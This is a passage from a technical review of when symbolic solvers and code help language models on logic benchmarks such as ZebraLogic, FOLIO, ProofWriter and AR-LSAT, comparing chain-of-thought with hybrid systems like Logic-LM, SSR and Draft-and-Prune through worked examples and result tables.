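A model can correctly answer "unprovable" by luck. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries, but in its reasoning summaries it named the missing fact for only 34 of those 84. For another 21 it named facts that could be proved, and for the rest it gave vague reasons or none. The exact counts are uncertain because GPT-5.5 sorted the summaries itself and the researchers checked a tenth of the problems by hand. Even so, a chain-of-thought answer of "unprovable" is weak evidence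 that no proof exists, especially for large problems.

### Larger search spaces

Some problems are hard because there are many possibilities to rule out. Zebra puzzles are the standard example. In one of them, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row. One reads romance, one science fiction and one mystery, and they eat grilled cheese, spaghetti and pizza for lunch. The clues are:

- Eric lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
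- The science fiction reader lives in the third house.
- The mystery reader lives somewhere to the right of Eric.
- There is one house between the pizza eater and Peter.

The mystery reader can't be in the third house and must be to the right of Eric, so Eric is in the first house and the mystery reader is in the second. Peter and the pizza eater live in the first and third houses, so Peter is in the third and reads science fiction.

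In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025), GPT-4o got this puzzle wrong with CoT. Its chain of thought ruled out the third house for Peter because the science fiction reader lives there. But Peter can be the science fiction reader, so this step eliminated the correct answer.

With offloading, the model writes one line of Python per clue, and a program library searches for house numbers that fit. In the format of the study's prompt, the clues become:

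```
problem.addConstraint(lambda e, s: e == s - 1, ("Eric", "spaghetti"))
problem.addConstraint(lambda f: f == 3, ("science fiction",))
problem.addConstraint(lambda m, e: m > e, ("mystery", "Eric"))
problem.addConstraint(lambda z, p: abs(z - p) == 2, ("pizza", "Peter"))
```

A few more lines specify that no two people share a house, a type of book or a lunch, and the model never has to work out where Peter lives.

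The puzzles come from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which generated 1,000 of them, 40 for each of 25 sizes. A puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ features per house has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements before the clues rule any out. That gives 216 arrangements for the puzzle above and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six houses with six features. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy as the puzzles get larger.

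| Houses × features | Possible arrangements | CoT | Python | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 5 × 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| 6 × 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

Over all sizes, CoT scored 28.2% and Python 71.7%. Both declined with size, but CoT declined much earlier.

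Part of the gap is due to the prompts. The Python prompt included a worked example that turned each sentence into a line of code. Without that example, Python scored 38.1%, only about ten points above CoT. The model could also rewrite a program up to ten times if it had a syntax error. The CoT scores came from Lin and colleagues' public leaderboard. They say their prompt includes one solved puzzle, so CoT probably had an example too, though not one that He and Wang tuned for this comparison.

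Prolog scored zero on the eight largest puzzle sizes because the programs ran out of memory, so those scores don't show that GPT-4o translated the puzzles badly. On the other 17 sizes, Prolog averaged 86.5% and Python 88.1%, so the two languages worked about equally well as long as the search finished.

The larger number of clues in bigger puzzles probably doesn't fully explain Python's decline. If every clue had the same chance of a translation error, a fall from 87.5% to 12.5% would require about 16 times as many clues. The three-by-three puzzles printed in the two papers have four to six clues each, so a six-by-six puzzle would need about 80, but the average over all puzzles is 10.4. Other causes may include searches that ran too long or kinds of clues that are harder to translate. The Z3 solver can handle these puzzles, since Lin and colleagues ran it 32 times on each one to measure how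 much backtracking was needed. A faster solver might therefore have improved the results for offloading on large puzzles.

### Reasoning models on Zebra puzzles

By early 2025, reasoning models working without tools had overtaken GPT-4o with Python. Lin and colleagues sort the puzzles into four groups by number of possible arrangements. The Python column averages He and Wang's results over the same groups.

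| Possible arrangements | GPT-4o, CoT | GPT-4o, Python | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 80.0% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 19.6% | 82.5% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 2.5% | 64.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% |
| Over 10¹⁰ | 0.5% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 42.5% |

The figures for OpenAI's o1 are slightly high because they are the best of three runs. Reasoning models can try an assumption, notice a contradiction and go back, much as a solver does, but they have to write out the search. The earlier o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning for each time the solver Z3 had to backtrack. Above about 30 backtracks, o1-preview's reasoning stopped getting longer as the puzzles got harder.

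Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard lists 97.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking. If that is the share of puzzles solved completely, the model missed 27 out of 1,000. Even if all 27 were in the hardest group of 200, it solved over 86% of that group. The puzzles have been public for some time, so models may have seen some in training. Still, GPT-4o's large gain from a solver is weak evidence of how much a solver would help the best models on puzzles of these sizes.

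Larger puzzles or irrelevant clues can make the task hard again. ZebraLogic puzzles include only the clues needed to solve them. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds irrelevant clues, and five of them lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on four-by-five puzzles by about 15 percentage points. A solver gives the same answer with or without irrelevant clues, as long as they are translated correctly.

Solvers can also help during training. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used one to reward reasoning steps that were valid and added something new. This raised accuracy on ZebraLogic by up to 50 points over the untrained models, and the trained models also beat Logic-LM. Training with a solver can therefore give a model's own reasoning some of the benefits of exact deduction.

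### Larger numbers

One of He and Wang's comparisons comes close to changing only one property of the problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GSM-Hard replaces a number in each with a larger one. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it was given no worked example for either programming language.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | 94.6% | 69.1% |
| Python | 87.7% | 75.7% |
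| Prolog | 85.8% | 71.3% |

CoT led by seven points on the original problems but trailed Python by almost seven after the numbers were changed. The solver calculates exactly whatever the size of the numbers, so arithmetic errors can't be why the programs lost 12 to 15 points. The new numbers can be negative or fractional, which may make some of the stories harder to interpret.

### Facts that the text leaves out

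CoT probably does better on the original mathematics problems because their wording only implies some of the information. The effect is much larger on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with lists of relevant and irrelevant facts. On 300 of these questions, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with CoT and 27.4% with Prolog.

One question is which measurement is best expressed in light-years. Two of the 25 facts are that light-years are a unit of distance and that stars are light-years apart. GPT-4o combined them in its chain of thought and answered "the distance between stars".

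In the Prolog version, GPT-4o translated all 25 sentences, including the one about stars. It then had to define what the question meant. The relevant lines follow, with the variable shortened to M. In Prolog, ":-" means "if".

```
located_apart(stars, light_years).
used_for(light_years, measuring_length).
used_for(light_years, measuring_distance).
measure_of(distance_moved, how_far_object_moves).

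best_expressed_in_light_years(M) :-
    used_for(light_years, measuring_length),
    used_for(light_years, measuring_distance),
    measure_of(M, how_far_object_moves).
```

The first two conditions are true whatever M is, so only the third selects an answer. The third condition fits "distance moved", which would mean that light-years are the best unit for a morning walk. The solver does not use the fact about stars, because no rule states that things light-years apart have a distance between them. A reader supplies this connection without noticing, but the solver cannot, as with Harry in the FOLIO problem.

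The 54-point gap probably overstates the weakness of offloading. The Prolog prompt had no worked example, and on the Zebra puzzles adding one raised Prolog's score from 28.9% to 58.8%. With CoT, GPT-4o may also have already known many of the answers, as someone who has heard of light-years can answer this question without reading the 25 facts.

### Implausible wording

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Researchers can test models for a similar bias by changing a problem's words while keeping its logic. For example, "all cats are mammals" might become "all cats are trumpets". If the rest of the problem changes to match, the correct label stays the same.

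*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* makes this comparison on the 81 FOLIO problems with implausible nouns. It tests CoT, LINC and a combination called NSCoT, in which the model writes a sentence of reasoning before each formula and Prover9 still does the deduction. Each table cell gives accuracy on the original problems, then on the changed ones.

| Model | CoT | LINC | NSCoT |
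|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% → 61.7% | 60.5% → 56.8% | 54.3% → 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 72.8% | 60.5% → 55.6% | 60.5% → 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% → 86.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 63.0% → 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% → 90.1% | 69.1% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% → 90.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% | 75.3% → 74.1% |

LINC was stable with every model, changing by at most four problems out of 81. CoT was about as stable with three of the models but lost 20 to 26 points with the other two. Direct answers without reasoning were the least stable, losing between 11 and 41 points.

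LINC was stable, but CoT was more accurate with all five models, even on the implausible problems. A method can be stable because it makes the same translation errors whatever the subject.

NSCoT was as stable as LINC, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On these 81 problems, it beat LINC with only one model. On the full set of 204 FOLIO validation problems, which have no implausible versions, it beat LINC with all five models, by 1 to 10 points, but trailed CoT by 2 to 14. The larger set is better evidence of the gain. With Qwen2.5 7B, formulas failed to run slightly more often with NSCoT (18% of attempts) than with LINC (17%), so that model's eight-point improvement must have come from better formulas among those that ran.

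This design can't fully separate belief bias from memory. The original FOLIO problems were public, and a model may have seen them or similar sentences during training. The new nouns make a problem both less believable and less familiar. A stricter test would use new problems and vary the validity and believability of their conclusions independently.

### Ambiguous words and the order of premises

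Changing a single word can also affect accuracy. Many general rules in FLD×2 begin with "some" or "something", which models often read as a claim about one particular thing. Juran and colleagues changed only this word in 161 problems, for example from "Something that…" to "Everything that…". Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both improvements are borderline, given the uncertainty. The models answered without a solver, but the same ambiguity would probably affect offloading, because a model that misreads the rule would write "there is at least one" in the formula instead of "all".

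Names had a much larger effect on older models. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different names, and Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two have the same logical structure. They cite an earlier study in which renaming cut the accuracy of models before o1 from as much as 62.6% to under 5%.

The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, so a solver that finishes its search gives the same label in any order. A language model processes the premises in sequence, and their order can affect its answer. Reversing the premises reduced a 2022 model's accuracy to chance on PrOntoQA's five-step problems, but that result doesn't show how much current reasoning models depend on the order.

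### The mix of problems in a test

The choice between the methods for a particular use also depends on how often deep proofs, large searches and unstated facts occur there. None of these test sets samples the questions people actually ask. The ProofWriter sample covers all depths equally, and ZebraLogic covers all sizes equally, which makes trends easier to see.

Average scores depend on the mix of easy and hard puzzles. GPT-4o gained about 19 points from using Python on the puzzles He and Wang class as easy and 53 on the hard ones. Because 28% of their puzzles are easy, the overall gain is 43.5 points. If 90% were easy, the expected gain would be about 22 points.

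Problems that people write may also differ considerably from generated ones. Juran and colleagues found that determining a definite or Uncertain label in the corrected FOLIO requires 4.1 of 6.6 premises on average, while 85 to 90% of the facts in a ProofWriter problem go unused. The contract clauses in the previous section are closer to everyday use, and the main difficulty with them was deciding which unstated assumptions to allow.

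## Trials of combined systems

In the 2023 LINC study, at least one of the two methods solved 161 of the 182 FOLIO problems. No real system should expect to reach that score, because it would have to know which answer to trust whenever only one was right. Both methods were right on 108 problems and both were wrong on 21, so the choice matters on the other 53. A system that picks the right method for a share $r$ of these solves

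$$108 + 53r$$

problems. Tossing a coin gives 134 or 135, slightly fewer than the 137 that CoT solved alone. To beat CoT, the system has to pick correctly more than 55% of the time. It therefore needs some signal, available without the answer key, of which answer is more likely to be right. The systems below differ mainly in the signal they use.

### Falling back on CoT when the formulas do not run

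Logic-LM, one of the three solver systems from 2023, uses the simplest signal, which is whether the solver can run the formulas. If it can, the system accepts whatever answer the solver gives. Otherwise, the system uses the model's CoT answer. The table shows the results with GPT-4. LogicalDeduction contains ordering puzzles, and AR-LSAT contains law school admission puzzles.

| Test set | CoT | Logic-LM | Execution rate | Executable accuracy |
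|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The PrOntoQA row shows the weakness of this design. Every formalization ran, so the system never used CoT, although CoT alone was right almost every time. The fallback can repair only failures that the solver reports. In one ordering puzzle, for example, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a valid formula that put Dan above Eve, so the solver reported no error. A mismatch such as `OwnsCat` and `HasCat` also produces no error, because the solver answers Uncertain.

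On FOLIO, the percentages correspond to about 163 problems whose formalizations ran, of which the solver got 131 right. The other 41 went to CoT, which got 30 right. Because the system matches CoT on those 41 by design, its lead of 17 problems over CoT must come entirely from the 163 that the solver handled. On AR-LSAT, the solver handled only a third of the problems, and CoT produced more than half of the system's right answers.

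Pan and colleagues also tested Logic-LM's repair loop, which gives the model the solver's error message and some examples of corrected mistakes before it tries again. On FOLIO with GPT-4, this raised the execution rate from 79.9% to 85.8%, but executable accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. This means about 12 more formalizations ran, and about 9 of them gave the right answer. CoT would have got about 9 of those 12 right anyway, judging by its success rate on the problems where the formulas had failed. Repair was more useful with the weaker GPT-3.5. About 27 of 36 repaired formalizations (75%) gave the right answer, while CoT was right on about 60% of the problems it received.

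A later test of repair is harder to interpret. Ni and colleagues gave GPT-4o zero to three rounds of repair on AR-LSAT, with one formalization per problem.

| Rounds of repair | Execution rate | Executable accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that two rounds work best. But only about 6 of the 230 programs still failed after two rounds, so a third round could have changed at most 6 answers, yet the number of correct answers fell by 21. Most of that drop must come from random differences between runs. The rise in the execution rate is more believable, but it did little to raise the share of running programs that were correct.

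### A fallback that also handles contradictions and gaps

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, describe a system called SSR that adds two further signals. It works as follows.

1. The model translates the problem. SSR replaces any malformed formula with a placeholder that carries no information. If there is more than one placeholder, or if the question itself is malformed, SSR gives up on the solver and uses CoT.
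2. Z3 tests each possible answer against the formulas. If exactly one is consistent with them, that is the result.
3. If none is consistent, the formulas contradict each other. SSR then looks for the answer that requires giving up the least.
4. If several are consistent, SSR searches for a single missing fact that would settle the question, and asks the model whether the text or common sense supports it.

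For the third step, every formula $\varphi$ has a weight

$$w(\varphi) = e^{-H(\varphi)},$$

where $H(\varphi)$ measures how uncertain the model was, on average, about the words of the formula as it wrote them. Suppose a translation of the Mira problem contains both `OwnsCat(Mira)`, with weight 0.9, and `-OwnsCat(Mira)`, with weight 0.4, and that the other formulas also have weight 0.9. To conclude that Mira owns a lamp, SSR has to drop only the formula with weight 0.4. To conclude that she doesn't, it has to drop one with weight 0.9. It answers True. With equal weights, the two would tie and the answer would be Unknown.

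The fourth step deals with facts such as Mira's Siamese. The formulas allow both answers, and the solver can work out that adding `OwnsCat(Mira)` would leave only one. The model then has to judge whether Mira owns a cat, which is much easier than the original question. However, letting the model add facts gives up the solver's usual protection against invented premises. Problems whose right label is Uncertain often also have a fact that would settle them, and a model that accepts such a fact too readily turns a right answer into a wrong one.

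The researchers took 200 problems from each test set and ran every method five times. The table gives average accuracy on two of the four sets.

| Model | ProofWriter: CoT | Logic-LM | SSR | FOLIO: CoT | Logic-LM | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.1% | 77.9% | 86.0% | 64.5% | 62.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | 89.0% | 98.9% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 70.5% | 76.1% | 75.2% |
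| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 78.1% |

The comparison with CoT is probably unfair to the newer models. The researchers limited every response to 1,000 tokens and used the CoT prompt to tell the model to avoid overly long explanations. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes much more than 1,000 tokens. Its 72.5% on ProofWriter is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke that strong models from 2025 nearly solve such problems with CoT. The gains on FOLIO are small regardless. GPT-5.4 gained 3.6 points, or about seven problems out of 200.

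For Qwen, the paper also counts the right answers from each branch.

| Test set | Answered by Z3 | Right | Answered by CoT | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 198 | 98% | 2 | 50% |
| ProofWriter | 158 | 94% | 42 | 55% |
| FOLIO | 93 | 80% | 106 | 59% |
| LogicalDeduction | 152 | 82% | 48 | 54% |

The FOLIO counts imply 69% accuracy overall, not the 64.6% in the main results, so the counts may contain a mistake. On FOLIO, more than half of the answers came from CoT, which limits how far SSR's score could differ from CoT's. On all three of the larger CoT branches, CoT did worse than on the full test set. Wang and colleagues infer that problems that are hard to translate are also hard to reason about. This would make fallback less useful in general, because the second method would get the problems it is least likely to solve. But the FOLIO results for Logic-LM with GPT-4 don't show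 this pattern. CoT got about 73% of the untranslatable problems right, compared with 71% of all problems.

Most of SSR's benefit seems to come from filtering out malformed formulas. Without the filter, Qwen's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 64.5% to 48.0%. Replacing the confidence weights with equal ones lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any test set.

Wang and colleagues trace most of SSR's failures to five kinds of translation error. The model may treat a category as an individual, write malformed predicates, mishandle irrelevant sentences, give one property two names, or mistranslate the question. A mistranslated question can pass every check, as happened in a puzzle about five birds on a branch. From left to right, the birds are a cardinal, a hawk, an owl, a raven and a hummingbird, and the question is which is second from the left. The model translated all the clues correctly but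 asked the solver for position 1. Exactly one answer was consistent with the formulas, so SSR returned the cardinal instead of the hawk.

A FOLIO problem about the tennis player Djokovic shows the limits of the fourth step. Its premises say that every well-paid person lives in a tax haven, and that Djokovic is well paid if he is a famous athlete. The second premise contains a typo ("lives in well paid"), which the model turned into a new predicate, `Lives_in_well_paid`, unrelated to `Well_paid`. As a result, Z3 could not determine whether he lives in a tax haven. SSR then worked backwards from the conclusion. Djokovic would live in a tax haven if he were well paid, would be well paid if he were a celebrity, and would be a celebrity if he were an Oscar-nominated actor. SSR asked the model only whether he was an Oscar-nominated actor, and the model sensibly said no. If SSR had asked whether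 he was well paid, the model would probably have said yes.

### Trusting only the solver's definite answers

Another design accepts the solver's answer only if it is True or False, and otherwise uses CoT. If translations mostly lose information, these answers should be more reliable than Uncertain, because under monotonicity restoring a lost premise can't invalidate a proof. Logic-LM, by contrast, accepts Uncertain like any other solver answer.

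The LINC results can be used to estimate how well this rule would have done with GPT-4 on FOLIO. LINC gave about 75 definite answers, of which about 70 were right. The rule keeps all 75 and uses CoT for the other 107 problems. It is unclear how many of those 107 CoT solved.

Based on the paired table alone, the rule's total could be anywhere from 132 to 161, compared with 137 for CoT by itself. CoT solved 108 of the 132 problems that LINC solved, but the table doesn't show how many of those 108 LINC answered definitely and how many it marked Uncertain. It also doesn't show how many of the 29 problems that only CoT solved were among LINC's five wrong definite answers.

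The counts for each label narrow the range. CoT solved about 87 problems labeled True or False. CoT alone solved 29 problems across all labels, and at most about four of these were labeled Uncertain, because LINC missed only about four problems with that label. LINC therefore missed between 25 and 29 of the 87, which means CoT solved between 58 and 62 of the 70 problems on which LINC's definite answer was right. CoT may also have solved up to five problems on which LINC's definite answer was wrong.

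| Part of the test | Problems | Right with CoT alone | Right with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC answered True or False | 75 | 58 to 67 | 70 |
| All others | 107 | 70 to 79 | 70 to 79 |
| Total | 182 | 137 | 140 to 149 |

The rule would have solved 3 to 12 more problems, for an accuracy of 77% to 82%. The label counts come from rounded percentages and could each be off by one or two, so the gain might disappear at the lower end. The estimate also covers only one test with a 2023 model, in which each method took ten attempts per problem.

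The rule helps whenever the solver's definite answers are correct more often than CoT's answers to the same problems, which here was 93% against somewhere between 77% and 89%. It cannot lower accuracy if every definite answer is correct, as in Canoğlu and Qara's tests of newer models on ProofWriter. Their own system uses the opposite order, keeping the model's True and False answers and sending only the Uncertain ones to Prover9. On the LINC counts, that order would have scored between about 137 and 149, so the data don't show which order is better.

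Both versions leave some errors uncorrected. If LINC misses a fact and CoT misses the proof, as in the problem about Greyhounds and Boeing 707s, the answer remains Uncertain whichever method runs first. As models write stronger formulas, with more added common sense, a definite answer from a solver may become a less reliable sign that the answer is correct.

### Voting over prose, code and truth tables

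In the Mixture-of-Thought system of Zheng and colleagues, a model solves each problem in prose, as a Python program and as a truth table, and the system takes the majority answer. If all three answers differ, it picks one at random. The system uses no solver, so the model works out the result itself in all three forms.

In the truth-table form, the model lists combinations of true and false for the relevant statements and crosses out those that break a premise. If the conclusion holds in every remaining combination, the answer is True. If it holds in none, the answer is False, and otherwise it is Uncertain. The Mira problem has three statements, that she is a librarian, owns a cat and owns a lamp, which give eight combinations. The premises rule out all but the one in which all three are true.

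This procedure is as reliable as a solver when carried out correctly, but the model can make the same mistakes in a table as in prose. The paper prints a truth table for the problem about Bonnie and the talent shows. The premises state that inactive members chaperone dances and that chaperones are not students. The model invalidly inferred that if Bonnie is not inactive, she is not a chaperone, and that if she is not a chaperone, she is a student. It also wrote down a premise that isn't in the text. Its answer, Uncertain, was still correct.

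Zheng and colleagues chose the truth table because most errors in prose reasoning were reversed rules or missed cases, which a table listing every case should prevent. The other two classes of error were misquoted premises and use of outside knowledge.

The models were also trained to use the three forms. In each of two or three rounds, a model attempted 1,000 training problems in every form, then learned from its own attempts that had the right answer and format. The table shows the effects of the training and the vote separately.

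| Model and test set | Prose, before training | Best single form, after training | Vote over three forms, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, FOLIO | 42.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ProofWriter | 39.8% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FOLIO | 69.5% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ProofWriter | 61.2% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, FOLIO | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ProofWriter | 60.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |

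Training added between 4 and 23 points, and voting added between 1 and 3. Voting also fell far short of the largest possible gain. After training, at least one of Qwen's three forms solved 181 of the 203 FOLIO problems and 544 of the 600 ProofWriter problems. Compared with the best single form, the vote solved 5 more FOLIO problems out of a possible 27, and about 16 more ProofWriter problems out of a possible 129.

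A majority vote can't do much better, because it misses most of the problems that only one form solves. If the other two forms agree on a wrong answer, they outvote the right one, and if their answers differ, the right one wins only one time in three. Before training, these problems made up 16.7% of FOLIO and 35.8% of ProofWriter, which Zheng and colleagues present as evidence that the forms complement each other.

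With the untrained Qwen, at least two forms were right on only 296 of the 600 ProofWriter problems, and exactly one was right on 215. Even if all 215 had ended in a three-way tie, random picks would have added about 72 correct answers, for a total of 61%, compared with 60.5% for prose alone. For the untrained Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports an actual vote on FOLIO, which scored 66.0%, below the 69.5% of prose alone. Voting helped only after training had brought the weaker forms closer to the level of prose. Training also reduced the number of ProofWriter problems that only one form solved from 215 to 120.

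Three answers also take more computation than one, so Zheng and colleagues compared the mixture with an equal number of attempts in a single form. They generated 128 answers per form with the trained Gemma-2-9B, then drew between 3 and 24 of them, either all from one form or equally from all three. The mixture had the highest accuracy at every number of attempts and was the most likely to include at least one right answer. Among the single forms, prose did best with few attempts, but at around 20 attempts truth tables were as likely as prose to include at least one right answer. This is good evidence that different forms of reasoning provide more useful variety than repeated chains of thought, at least for models of this size. It doesn't show what effect adding a solver to the vote would have.

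The mixture was most useful on hard problems. On FOLIO problems that take five to eight steps, it scored 73.0%, about nine points above the average for the single forms. On easy problems, it did slightly worse than the single forms.

### Choosing a method from the look of the problem

Before any reasoning takes place, a router sends each problem to the method that seems to suit it. HybridMind, which selects either natural language or a symbolic language for each problem, comes closest to choosing between CoT and a solver. Zheng and colleagues list its accuracy on FOLIO with GPT-3.5 as 76.6%, a little below the accuracy of their own voting method with the much smaller Gemma-2-9B.

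Other routers choose only among solvers. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to divide the input into separate questions, identify the type of logic each one needs, and translate it for the matching solver. The four solvers are Pyke, Prover9, Z3 and, for ordering puzzles, MiniZinc. The tests mix four familiar kinds of problem with a fifth, deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The table shows results for GPT-4o, which also received the router's classification of the problem type when it worked without a solver.

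| Test set | GPT-4o, no special prompt | GPT-4o, CoT | Routed to a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 91.6% | 90.2% | 99.4% |
| ProofWriter | 60.3% | 52.5% | 94.7% |
| FOLIO | 76.0% | 71.1% | 69.1% |
| Ordering puzzles (7 objects) | 74.4% | 71.0% | 95.6% |
| Clinical trials | 78.0% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| All five mixed | 75.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |

The router chose the intended solver 98% of the time. On FOLIO, however, the right choice would have been to use no solver, an option this router lacks. It picks the most suitable formal language without assessing whether the translation will succeed.

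To support routing, the study compares it with picking a solver at random, which lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 29.0%. A steep fall was inevitable, because a random pick from four solvers is right only a quarter of the time and Pyke can't solve an ordering puzzle written for MiniZinc. A system with one general solver would have been a more demanding comparison.

The high accuracy may depend on how different the test sets look, as in the earlier test where GPT-4 chose the formal language. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o ordering puzzles with three objects instead of seven, it often assigned them to the wrong type, and the system did worse on these easier puzzles than on the harder ones. The researchers suggest that a shorter text offers fewer clues to the type. Questions from real users may be even shorter and may mix several types. In another test, the system received three problems at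 once. It got all three right 54.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the best method without solvers. If its 92.1% accuracy on single problems had carried over, it would have got all three right about 78% of the time ($0.921^3$).

Choosing the right solver also helps little if the model can't write the formulas. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the right solver 97.7% of the time but solved only 12.6% of the mixed problems, mostly because its formulas didn't run. After training on 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations, it solved 50.1%, still below its 60.8% with plain CoT. The study's results for DeepSeek-V3.1 are harder to rely on because its CoT accuracy on PrOntoQA with the router's hint was 2.0%, when guessing gives 50%. A score that low suggests that the answers were cut off or that the scoring program couldn't read them.

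*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also routes only among solvers, in this case Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. The system first turns the text into a network of individuals, rules and constraints, then chooses a solver according to which of these dominate. It averages 78.7% over five test sets, compared with 69.6% for CoT and 74.5% for Logic-LM. But the CoT and Logic-LM figures match Pan and colleagues' 2023 results for GPT-4 to the second decimal, while Fan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, so the comparison mixes the effect of routing with the difference between the two models. Despite its higher average, the new system scores below Logic-LM on FOLIO (71.4% against 78.9%) and ProofWriter (73.6% against 79.7%).

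### Discarding translations that cannot be right

Draft-and-Prune, the system of Ni and colleagues, chooses among several formalizations of the same problem and uses CoT only as an optional fallback. For each attempt, the model drafts a plan in plain language that lists the objects, their possible values and how to express each clue. It then writes a program from the plan, with up to two rounds of repair, and the solver runs it. The model varies the plans randomly but writes each program in the most probable way, so the attempts differ more in how they interpret the problem than in their syntax.

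Each AR-LSAT question has five options, exactly one of which is correct. If a program accepts no option or more than one, the translation must be wrong, and the system discards it. The system then chooses an answer by vote among the remaining programs. With 20 attempts per problem, this raised GPT-4's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without the check for a single answer, going from 10 attempts to 20 had added less than a percentage point.

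The same step had no effect on ProofWriter, where accuracy was already 98%. The check would also be much weaker on that kind of question, because any consistent set of formulas gives exactly one of the labels True, False and Uncertain. For example, a translation of the Mira problem that leaves out the cat gives Uncertain and passes the check. Only contradictory formulas fail. The big gain on AR-LSAT thus depends on the guarantee that one of the listed answers is right, which few questions outside exams offer.

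Where the guarantee holds, the system comes close to its ceiling, which is the share of problems that at least one of its 20 attempts gets right. With GPT-4o, that ceiling was 83.9%, and the final vote was right on 78.0% of the problems, compared with 39.9% for a single attempt. Of the about 50 remaining errors, the system had discarded every program in 24, only wrong programs survived in 13, and the right answer lost the vote in another 13. A CoT fallback can help only with the first group. Adding one raised accuracy to 82.8%, so it corrected about 11 of the 24.

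The system uses about three times as many tokens per attempt as CoT, so a fair comparison has to account for that difference. These are GPT-4o's results on AR-LSAT, with majority voting for both methods.

| Attempts | CoT: accuracy | CoT: tokens per problem | Draft-and-Prune: accuracy | Draft-and-Prune: tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | 2,008 | 39.9% | 6,257 |
| 5 | 36.8% | 10,040 | 64.0% | 31,283 |
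| 20 | 38.4% | 40,162 | 78.0% | 125,134 |

Draft-and-Prune with five attempts was right far more often than chain-of-thought prompting with 20 chains, and it cost less. Sampling more chains hardly helped GPT-4o, presumably because it kept making the same mistakes.

Newer models need this help less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% with a single chain of thought and 93.8% with Draft-and-Prune using ten attempts. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with one chain and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. Kimi-K2.5's scores leave little room for improvement because the test itself contains errors. Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels among its 230 problems, and a ninth problem whose question belongs to a different text, so a system that made no mistakes would score only about 96%.
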